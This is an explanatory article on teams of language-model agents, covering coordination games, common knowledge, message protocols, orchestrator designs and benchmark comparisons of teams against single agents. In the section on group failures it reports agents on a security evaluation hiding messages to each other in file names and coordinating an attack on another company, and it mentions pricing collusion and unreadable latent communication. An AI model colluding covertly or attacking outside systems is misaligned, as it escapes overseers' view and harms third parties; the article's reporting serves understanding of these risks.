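# Collaboration among language-model agents: communication, negotiation, simulated social behaviour and collusion

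## What is a team of language-model agents, and what must it do to coordinate?

A team of language-model agents is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that can affect one another's work, usually by exchanging text. Software developers use such teams to write code, and social scientists use them to imitate groups of people. Much of the theory comes from game theory and from the study of distributed computer systems, where researchers were asking long before language models existed how separate machines can agree.

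### From model to agent

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Nearly all the models in this field are large language models, which continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text a model has available when it produces the next token is its context, which has a limited size. On its own, a language model keeps nothing from one use to the next. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a made-up news item. If a user tells the model that Google has a new chief executive, it can write a letter welcoming that person, but the model itself does not change, and the next user's session starts without the news.

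An agent is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps in the loop: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome, which enters its context for the next round. Ordinary software turns the model's text into actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and turns the results back into text. Words like "plans", "negotiates" and "colludes" mean only that the model produces output that would count as planning, negotiating or colluding if a person had produced it.

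Two agents can run on the same model and still behave as separate entities. Suppose a firm starts two copies of one model to build a website. It instructs one to write the code and the other to test it, so they have different roles, meaning the duties, information and permissions that each has in the team. Their tools differ, since the writer can edit files and the tester can only run them. After an hour their contexts differ too, because one has read design notes and the other error reports. If each saves notes to reread later, their memories also differ. Both still have the same principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, which here is the firm. Two shopping assistants on one model have different principals if one acts for a buyer and the other for a seller.

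The usual argument for using a team is that a single agent's instructions and context become crowded. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that as tasks grow, the skills they require start to conflict within a single prompt, and that splitting the work into roles eases the conflict. But Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups, and found that teams set up on purpose were rare in business in mid-2026. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits a job among several workers and combines their results. Elsewhere, agents mostly interacted by accident, through documents and calendars that their users shared.

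### Three games

Game theorists use payoff tables to describe choices that affect one another. In the tables below, agent A picks a row and agent B picks a column at the same time. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

In the first game two agents write two halves of one program, and each must choose a unit of length.

| | B: metres | B: feet |
|---|---|---|
| **A: metres** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
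| **A: feet** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game. The agents want exactly the same thing, and their only difficulty is settling on the same one of two good answers. Coordination, in the strict sense, is choosing actions that fit together. People often do this without speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store and each go to the spot that seems obvious to both.

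Now let two assistants arrange a meeting for two principals, one of whom prefers the morning and the other the afternoon.

| | B: morning | B: afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **A: morning** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: afternoon** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

This is a mixed-motive situation because both sides gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements. Without communication, the game has one equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone) that treats the two sides alike. In it, each assistant proposes its own principal's favourite time with probability 2/3. They then meet only 4/9 of the time, and each expects a payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 that either would get by giving way. The purpose of negotiation, in which the parties exchange proposals until they settle on one agreement, is to avoid this loss.

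The third game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents from different firms each hold data that would help the other, but each loses something by handing it over.

| | B: share | B: withhold |
|---|---|---|
| **A: share** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A: withhold** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by withholding whether B shares (4 rather than 3) or withholds (1 rather than 0), and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get 1, although both would get 3 by sharing. Talking doesn't solve this by itself, because an agent that promises to share still does better by breaking its promise. David Hume described the same problem in 1740 with two farmers who each need help at harvest. Neither expects his help to be returned, so neither helps, and both let the other's corn rot. In the narrow sense, cooperation means sharing despite the incentive to withhold. Many authors use the word more loosely, for any successful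 joint action.

### Common knowledge

In practice, one message is often enough to settle the first game. A writes "use metres" and B complies. But A can safely act on the plan only if B has received it, and B can rely on A only if A can tell that B received it. A strict guarantee requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone has heard. When one student announces that the instructor will be late, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge.

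*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines common knowledge formally. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The paper uses this definition to analyse an old puzzle in which two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends word to attack at dawn. When the message arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows. B sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B does not know whether it arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, so no finite number of messages can make the plan common knowledge.

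To prove this, suppose some procedure guaranteed a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it could work. That number cannot be zero, because B would then never have heard of the attack. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must also attack whether or not it arrived. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

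This rules out a guarantee, but most teams can work without one. If B can start a few minutes late without much harm, a message and an acknowledgement are enough, and Halpern and Moses define weaker states of group knowledge for parties who only need to act within some fixed time of each other. They also describe a setting without this problem, in which processors draw everything they know from one common memory. A shared file brings language-model agents closer to that condition than private messages do, but only if each agent has the file in its context and can rely on the others having it too.

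Language models add a more basic problem, because their messages may be false. Agents cannot come to know something untrue, however many acknowledgements they exchange. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) documents this in pairs of agents that fetch and place household objects. One agent reported a phase of the task complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped with the work unfinished. In the same episodes without a message channel, the agents carried on and completed the remaining steps.

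### Four agents and four jobs

Besides settling on one shared plan, a team must divide its work, which is harder when its members are alike. If there are four jobs, each needing one agent, and four agents each pick a job at random without seeing the other picks, there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely outcomes. In 4! = 24 of them the picks all differ, so the team covers every job with probability 24/256, or about 9%. If the agents start afresh after each failure, they need about eleven attempts on average. Four identical agents that do not randomise always choose the same job as each other, so every attempt leaves three jobs undone.

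Copies of a real language model usually fall between these cases, because they randomise a little but favour the same jobs. If each agent picks the first job with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1, the chance of covering all four is 24 × 0.7 × 0.1³, under 2%. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theory of Scene* that agents drawing independently from one shared distribution do best by choosing each job with equal probability, which covers all four 9.4% of the time. As long as they draw this way, changing the model or prompt, or making the output more random, cannot raise that limit.

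Something has to break the symmetry between the agents. A role does this if it comes with a rule, such as that agent 3 takes job 3. Taking turns also works, because the second agent can see what the first has taken. Messages work if one agent speaks first, but if all four announce at once that they will take the first job, they still haven't divided the jobs.

Agents need more than different role names to divide work between them. Yuan and colleagues had two copies of a mid-sized open model divide eight coloured balls, where neither agent got a ball if both grabbed it at once. With randomness switched off, naming one agent Leader and the other Follower never produced a complete success, because the names didn't determine who should take which ball. The researchers then had each agent work out from the scene whether a target needed one agent or both, derive a division of labour for the whole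 team, and do the part that matched its role. Across three settings of this kind, with some randomness allowed, success rose from 41% under an ordinary reason-then-act prompt to 99%. When both agents had to choose the same target, the ordinary prompt already succeeded 97% of the time.

Stronger models seem to have less trouble. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of copies play single-round games without messages, telling each copy only that its counterpart ran the same model. A score of 0 matched an equilibrium of uncoordinated play, 1 was the best joint outcome and −1 the worst. Several small open models scored below −0.5 in games that reward different choices, but above zero when the game rewarded matching. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in both kinds of game. Two agents drawing their choices from the same distribution cannot score nearly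 that high when they need to choose differently, so the copies must have used some difference between them, probably their positions as Player 1 and Player 2. The open models did much worse in larger teams, but the study did not test the strongest models there.

### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

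Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The model is old, but the difficulty does not depend on its weakness, because either rule works when all drivers follow it.

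Conflict arises between agents with different goals. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another. In their example, an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many assistants do this, tables stay empty while other diners can't get reservations.

Collusion is cooperation that somebody had good reason to prevent, such as when sellers' pricing agents keep prices high at their customers' expense. It can also happen where no money is involved. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents that should have been working independently on a security evaluation left each other hidden messages in the file names of a compromised software store, and coordinated an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

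Good cooperation and collusion can have the same payoffs for the agents involved. If "share" in the prisoner's dilemma above becomes "keep the price high", the outcome worth 3 to each seller is the one that harms customers. A remedy for one failure can therefore worsen another. Training agents to work under an orchestrator is a sensible measure against miscoordination, but according to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was an important reason why its agents deferred to one another during the attack.

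### Tools and simulations

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) divides research on teams of agents into task collaboration, where the agents are a tool for getting something done, and social simulation, where they imitate people, as in Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents. A team of coding agents succeeds if the program runs and the cost is acceptable, even if the agents behave nothing like human engineers. A simulation succeeds only if its agents do what people would do, including making mistakes. Evidence about one kind of team therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other. Four agents that all choose the same job are a defective team, but they might accurately simulate four people who would have done the same. Agents that imitate small talk convincingly in a simulated town give no reason to expect that they could write software together.

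## How are the agents' roles, messages and turns designed?

A communication protocol is the set of rules for who may send what to whom, when, in what form, and when the exchange ends. Two teams can have the same model, tools and task and differ only in these rules. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) say a designer must also settle which agents have the authority to decide, how their outputs are combined into one result, and what happens when an agent fails.

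A role usually consists of instructions at the start of an agent's context, plus a list of the tools the agent may use. Some developers write all the roles in advance, while others let agents recruit or create teammates as the work goes on. Qi and colleagues note that fixed roles make responsibilities clear but work poorly when the task changes, and that flexible roles need extra coordination.

### Five ways to connect eight agents

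Suppose a website has crashed and its owner asks eight agents to find out why.

In the simplest design, each agent works alone and sends its answer to a program that counts the answers as votes, so the agents exchange no messages. This suits questions with short answers that can match exactly. Long reports will not produce a majority, so they need a further step, such as another model that picks one or merges them.

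An orchestrator can instead split the job among seven workers. It might tell one to read the error logs and another to check the database. It sends seven assignments and receives seven results, which makes 14 messages. The workers don't need to know about each other. But every message passes through the orchestrator, whose context has to hold all seven results. If it splits the job badly, the whole team works on the wrong things.

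In a debate, each agent writes an answer, reads the others' answers and then writes a revised one with its reasons. This continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the agents agree, and a vote or a judge settles any remaining disagreement. Debate can expose an agent's mistake or spread it to the others. If eight agents each write to all the others, one round takes 8 × 7 = 56 messages.

A chain gives the agents a fixed order. The first writes a document, the second uses it to write another, and so on, with seven handovers in all. Each step produces a document, so it is easy to see where something went wrong. However, each agent has to wait for the one before it, and an early mistake reaches every later agent. Some chains therefore let agents send comments back to earlier ones. In the software team of *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025),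 the architect and the tester can suggest corrections to the developer's code before it moves on.

Finally, the agents can share a board or forum. Each agent posts its findings once, and the others read what they need. Eight agents write only eight posts, but if each one reads all the others' posts, there are still 56 readings.

| Design | One round with n agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
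| Independent agents and a vote | n answers to the counter | 8 | 16 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 2(n − 1) messages | 14 | 30 |
| Everyone writes to everyone | n(n − 1) messages | 56 | 240 |
| Chain | n − 1 handovers | 7 | 15 |
| Shared board | n posts, up to n(n − 1) readings | 8 posts, 56 readings | 16 posts, 240 readings |

Reading messages also uses tokens. If each message is 300 tokens long, eight agents read a total of 16,800 tokens in a full round of debate, compared with 4,200 for an orchestrator and its workers. Three rounds of debate come to 50,400 tokens if each agent processes each message only once. But agents need the earlier messages in context whenever they reply, and reprocessing them each time doubles the total to 100,800.

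### ChatDev, MetaGPT and AutoGen

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company as a chain of conversations, each between two agents. The work moves from design to coding to testing, and each phase is divided into subtasks. In a code review, for example, a reviewer gives instructions and a programmer responds with changes until they agree or reach a limit. Only the result of each phase passes to the next, which keeps the agents' contexts short. Without further guidance, paired agents tended to swap roles, repeat instructions or send empty replies, so the developers gave both agents a detailed prompt at the start covering their roles and when to stop. The developers also encouraged the programmer agent to ask for missing details, such as the exact name of a software library, before answering.

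Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, replaced most of the conversation between agents with documents. The product manager agent turns the user's request into a list of requirements, which the architect uses to specify the files, data structures and interfaces. A project manager divides the work, engineers write the code, and a quality engineer writes tests. The researchers reasoned that agents distort information when they retell it in their own words, and that this is less likely when they fill in a document with required headings.

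MetaGPT also has a shared board, where agents publish their documents and subscribe to the kinds their role needs, so the architect receives the requirements but can ignore the test reports. Each agent starts once everything it depends on has arrived. In early versions, agents reviewed the code only by reading it and missed errors, so Hong and colleagues had the engineer run the code and try up to three times to fix what failed.

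Hong and colleagues reported that their system, MetaGPT, produced more coherent programs than earlier chat-based teams of agents. Qian and colleagues found that 88% of the programs written by their own system, ChatDev, ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. Neither result shows whether agents should talk or exchange documents, because the systems also differ in their prompts, subtasks and checks.

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a toolkit for building teams of agents. An agent that receives a message automatically replies to the sender, and the exchange continues until it reaches a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of replies. Each reply can come from a language model, a person or an ordinary program.

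One of their examples answers questions about a coffee supply chain. A user asks what would happen if a particular supplier could no longer ship to a particular roastery. An agent called the Commander passes the question to a Writer, which returns code. The Commander sends the code to a Safeguard, which checks whether it is safe to run. If it is, the Commander runs it and sends the output to the Writer, which returns an explanation for the user. When nothing goes wrong, this takes six messages among the three agents, and the Writer and the Safeguard never communicate directly.

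AutoGen can also run a group chat, in which a manager repeatedly picks the next speaker, collects its reply and sends it to everyone else. If all eight members speak once, the manager still delivers 56 copies, but each speaker can react to what the previous ones wrote. In a debate where everyone writes at the same time, agents can't react to each other's messages until the next round.

### What current systems do

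Current systems still use these designs, but the model often decides how many agents to start and what each should do. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally acts as an orchestrator that assigns tasks to helpers called subagents and collects their results.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental option that adds a shared board and direct messages. A lead agent writes a list of tasks, and its teammates claim them. The software locks a task while a teammate claims it, so two teammates can't both take it. This solves the earlier problem of four agents and four jobs without requiring the agents to agree on anything. A task that depends on others can't be claimed until those are complete. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a finished task as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on it.

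Each teammate also has a mailbox. A message goes to one named recipient, so an agent that wants to reach everybody has to send each a separate copy, and eight agents need 56 messages for each to write to all the others. Claude Code reports a message as sent once it reaches the recipient's mailbox, which doesn't show that the recipient has understood it or acted on it. Anthropic recommends starting with three to five teammates for most work. For a bug with an unknown cause, it suggests a debate in which five teammates each investigate a different explanation and try to disprove the others'.

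In May 2026, Anthropic added dynamic workflows (*A harness for every task*, 2026), in which the model writes a short program that starts the agents, passes results between them and determines what runs next. For example, one agent might list all the files in a project, and the program then starts a separate agent for each file to look for missing security checks. A run can involve dozens to hundreds of agents, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*. An ordinary orchestrator would have to take all their results into its context, but a workflow's program stores them and gives the model only the final answer. Workflows are somewhat less flexible, because the program follows its plan even if an agent discovers something that should change it.

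### Free text and structured messages

Free text lets an agent express things that no developer anticipated, but the recipient has to interpret them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point to two difficulties that older distributed systems did not have. A language model usually produces a message in roughly the expected form but isn't guaranteed to, and the meaning can drift over several exchanges even when no single step contains an obvious error.

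A structured message has fixed fields that software can check. In a Claude Code workflow, for example, the program can require an agent to reply in a specified format. If the agent still gets the format wrong after five attempts, the request fails and the malformed reply isn't passed on.

*G2CP* (Ben Khaled and Monticolo, 2026) restricts messages much further. Its agents diagnose faults in industrial machines and share a knowledge graph, a database of items with labelled links between them. If one agent asks another in plain English for the repair procedure for "bearing failure", the second may find instructions for a different bearing. In G2CP, the first agent sends a command that names bearing B-4521, the type of link to follow ("addressed by") and the number of links to follow. Each message also has a label, such as request, report or proposal. This idea comes from agent languages older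 than language models.

The researchers tested G2CP on 500 synthetic questions about a hydraulic press. Agents using G2CP answered 90% correctly, compared with 67% for agents that wrote free text and 74% for agents that used ordinary structured messages. The G2CP agents' messages averaged 768 tokens per question, compared with 2,847 for free text, although this leaves out the reasoning each agent did before sending them. Of 21 real cases from two companies, the G2CP agents diagnosed 18 correctly and the free-text agents 11.

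Part of the gain probably comes from the content of the messages rather than their format. When the researchers removed the instruction about how many links to follow, the agents searched too widely and retrieved irrelevant material, and G2CP's accuracy dropped to 74%, the same as with ordinary structured messages. An ordinary structured message could include the same instruction. G2CP also depends on the relevant facts being in the graph. One of its three failures on real cases involved a custom-modified part that was missing from the graph.

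A structured message can still be false. Software can check that a report has a field for test results, but the agent may have filled it in wrongly. G2CP partly avoids this problem because the recipient can run the same command and compare the results, but this wouldn't catch a mistake in the graph itself.

Agents running on the same model can also communicate without text. A model internally represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, and researchers have experimented with passing these lists directly from one agent to another. One agent then doesn't have to write text for the other to read, and the lists may preserve detail that a written summary would lose. However, they are useful only to a model with the same or a specially matched internal structure, and people cannot read them to find out what the agents have communicated.

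### Standards between companies

A format that works inside one team does not help when agents and tools come from different companies. If ten agents each need the same five tools, and every pair needs its own connection, developers have to build 50 connections. With a common standard, they adapt each agent and each tool once, which takes 15 adaptations.

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. It covers how a tool registers what it can do, how an agent sends it a request, and how the tool returns the answer. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets an agent find other agents built on different platforms, exchange messages with them and hand over tasks. Qi and colleagues compare such standards to the ones that made the internet possible, and list five more from 2024 and 2025.

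Two computers can exchange web pages without agreeing about anything on them. Similarly, two agents that use these standards to exchange tasks may still understand a task differently, and neither has any assurance that the other is competent or honest. The standards also leave developers to choose between a vote and a debate, and to settle who makes the final decision.

The Contract Net protocol (1980) specifies how to divide work. A manager announces a job, capable agents send bids, and the manager awards the job to the best bidder, which reports back when it has finished. With one manager and seven possible bidders, a job takes up to 16 messages (seven announcements, seven bids, one award and one report), while an orchestrator that simply assigns the job needs two. From the extra messages, the manager learns which agents are free and suited to the job. With language models, though, the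 reliability of this information depends on how well the agents judge their own abilities. Claude Code's task list doesn't use bids and gives each task to the first teammate to claim it.

### When everyone acts at once

A protocol also determines the order in which agents act. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) studied the effect of this order with the dining-philosophers problem, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up their left forks at the same moment, none remain, and each waits for a neighbour who is also waiting, which is called a deadlock. In practice, the forks could be files that only one agent can edit at a time.

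In DPBench, each philosopher is a language-model agent. At every step it can take its left fork, take its right fork, put down what it holds or wait. It sees only its own two forks and its own record of meals. An agent that gets both forks eats, and the forks return to the table. A game counts as deadlocked if all the forks are taken and nobody has two, or if any agent has not eaten enough after 30 steps.

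Agents that act simultaneously struggle to make different choices because they can't see what the others are choosing. Identical agents struggle to divide up jobs for the same reason. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested five models without letting them communicate, running 20 or 30 games in each condition.

| Model | Deadlocks, all acting at once | Deadlocks, taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
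| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

Agents that moved at random deadlocked less often than agents run by any of the models, because random agents rarely all do the same thing. But the samples are small, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2 (11% to 47%) overlaps the one for random moves, so the test does not show that the two differ. Taking turns usually helped, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 still failed often, mainly because their agents kept waiting until time ran out. All of these models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

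The researchers then changed one thing at a time, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often.

| Condition, all acting at once | Deadlocks | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents, no messages | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt: predict what your neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
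| Prompt: sometimes wait before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt: fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents, no messages | 10% | 1.11 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| Memory of three steps and one round of messages | 80% | 0.17 |

One round of messages made no detectable difference. With a single round, all the agents announce their plans at once and then have to move. If five agents announce that they will take the left fork, each has a reason to change its plan, but none knows which of the others will change theirs. Further rounds let them see each other's revised plans and adjust. With three rounds, the agents did what they had announced 76% of the time, so they were mostly using the messages to coordinate. The improvement required four to five times as many calls to the model.

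A suitable prompt worked as well without extra overhead. In the fixed-order condition, even-numbered agents had to take their right fork first and odd-numbered agents their left. Agents 0 and 1 then both reach first for the fork between them. One gets it and the other waits with empty hands, leaving its second fork free for someone else, so the agents can't all end up holding one fork each. With five agents, this condition produced the most meals, but it shared them less evenly than three rounds of messages did. Telling agents to wait occasionally also prevented deadlock, but they ate no more than agents that moved at random. These results show that the model can follow a good rule, but not that it would find one by itself. A prompt that described the actions but gave no goal led to deadlock every time.

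Increasing the group from five to ten agents cut deadlocks from 90% to 10% for Gemini and from 77% to 17% for Llama 4 Maverick. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to the deadlocked arrangement being a smaller share of all possible arrangements when there are more agents. This explanation works well if each agent picks left or right by tossing a coin, since the chance that all pick the same side on the first move is 1 in 16 with five agents and 1 in 512 with ten. But it doesn't fully explain the result for Gemini. If five agents are so alike that they all make the same first move 90% of the time, ten such agents should still do so about 81% of the time. Either many of the deadlocks developed over several moves, or the model behaved differently when the prompt mentioned ten philosophers.

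Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. The protocol's role is well supported for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but dismissing capability goes too far, because the five models ranged from 25% to 90% under the same protocol, and the researchers tried the longer discussions and alternative prompts on only one of them. They are more cautious in their practical advice, which is to give agents that compete for the same resources either an explicit rule about who goes first or several rounds of discussion before they act.

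Memory alone had no detectable effect, probably because the agents all remember much the same history from the same kind of position, so they are likely to draw the same conclusion from it. They also can't tell from past moves what a neighbour is about to do, and when all five take their left forks on the first move, they have nothing yet to remember. The researchers ran only 20 games in each memory condition, so they could have missed a modest benefit, and they did not test memory together with several rounds of messages.

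## When does a team do better than one agent with the same budget?

To test whether a team helps, researchers compare it with a single-agent baseline, which is one agent with the same model, the same tools and as many tokens as the whole team. If the team gets more tokens, its success may come from the extra computation. For example, if a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote among three copies answering independently will be right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time. But the three copies use three times as many tokens, and one agent that answered three times and took the majority answer would do just as well.

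Earlier claims that teams do better often ignored differences in budget. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) cites a research system from Anthropic in which an orchestrator and its subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself attributed much of the apparent advantage of such teams to increased computation. Other comparisons gave the team different prompts or tools. Many also used questions that a model can answer in a single step, where a vote removes random errors, but in longer tasks an early mistake can affect every later step.

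### One agent against four kinds of team

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports the largest controlled comparison. The researchers held the prompts, tools and computing budgets constant and varied only the model and how the agents were organised. Each trial used either a single agent or a team with one of four designs: independent workers, an orchestrator with workers, a debate, or a hybrid in which an orchestrator's workers could also write to each other. In the independent design, the system joined the workers' answers together without voting on or comparing them, so the results for this design don't apply to voting.

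The first version of the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reported tests of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model ran in all five arrangements on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which made 180 configurations. Two further benchmarks with eight models each brought the total to 260.

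| Benchmark | One agent | Independent workers | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on web pages) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in *Minecraft*) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

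Every type of team did much better than one agent in finance and much worse in PlanCraft. Debate gave the best results on BrowseComp-Plus (35%) and Workbench (66%), though the gains were small. Teams did 0.3% worse than one agent on average across all the benchmarks and designs, but this average is of little use for predicting how a team will do on a particular task.

Records of individual runs suggest why the finance and PlanCraft results differed so much. When an orchestrator handled a question about a merger, one worker could look at regulatory news, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations. None needed the others' results, and the orchestrator combined their findings at the end. A single agent had to go through the same sources in sequence and covered them less thoroughly. In PlanCraft, one agent could make a diorite wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move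 the diorite to the crafting grid and craft the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were pointless, because a lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The messages between agents also used tokens that the third agent could have used for its own work.

It isn't clear that the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched all systems on total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. But they also report that the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per token as the orchestrator's team, although the two succeeded about equally often (46.6% and 46.3%). That would mean the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the teams' losses are stronger evidence against teams than they look, and some of their gain in finance may have come from extra computation.

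### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression, an equation that predicts the success rate from measured properties of the model, the task and the team. One of its inputs is how well a single agent does on the same task. Leaving aside the smaller terms, the predicted benefit of a larger team is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × s,

where s is the single-agent success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below its average. The benefit falls as s rises and reaches zero at s = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. There is a simple reason to expect something like this. An agent that already succeeds 80% of the time leaves only 20 points for a team to gain, while the team still has to pay for its messages.

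According to the journal article, the threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of 16 validation configurations (94%), each of which paired a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. However, each result came from only 20 tasks, with a typical margin of error of 20 percentage points.

The full equation explained 37% of the variation in success among configurations set aside for testing, or 41% with a different measure of model capability. A simpler equation, using only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%. The full equation was better at ranking, and correctly predicted the best of the five arrangements in 87% of the test configurations. But the test configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% figure doesn't show how well the equation would work on a new kind of task.

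The location of the threshold is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. The −0.236 coefficient is also no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the 260 configurations coming from only six benchmarks. The coefficient for the single-agent score by itself stays significant, but it mostly reflects that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

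Even the average results include exceptions to the threshold. A single agent succeeded 63% of the time on Workbench, yet debate did slightly better. Adding an orchestrator lowered performance on Terminal-Bench, even though a single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. Kim and colleagues reasonably call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

They also estimated from run records that independent workers amplified errors 17.2 times and an orchestrator's team 4.4 times. These figures describe the extra work that errors create, but teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

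### What a handoff can lose

Tran and Kiela, of Stanford University, give a mathematical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team on the same budget. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M a message that one team member writes from C for the next. M can tell the receiver about Y only what was already in C. A theorem called the data processing inequality therefore gives

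I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose a crash has four equally likely causes, and the logs contain two clues, each of which halves the number of possibilities. An agent with both clues can name the cause. If its message mentions only one, the next agent must guess between two causes and will be right half the time. The mutual information with the cause has fallen from two bits to one. In general, an agent with the full context could write the message itself and then do whatever the receiver would have done, so the lowest error rate achievable from the context can't be higher than the lowest achievable from the message.

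This limit applies to ideal readers, which real models are not. A message can be very useful to a real model even if it contains no new information in this sense. For example, the prime factors of a large number follow from the number itself, but receiving them saves an agent a lot of computation. The argument also assumes that the single agent has all the relevant material in its context. If team members search different places, they may find things that one agent would never have read.

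Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require linking several facts. They used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave one agent and a whole team the same limit on thinking tokens (those used for reasoning before the final answer). The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
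|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

A limit of 100 tokens left too little room for useful reasoning under any arrangement. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent was ahead, and with 10,000, debate and the judge had almost caught up. These results support the claim that one agent usually matches a team on such questions, but not the claim that it always beats a team. Tran and Kiela chose the chain as their main comparison because it is the closest counterpart to a single line of reasoning. The chain was also the weakest design at the highest limit, so the main comparison makes teams look worse than the full results do.

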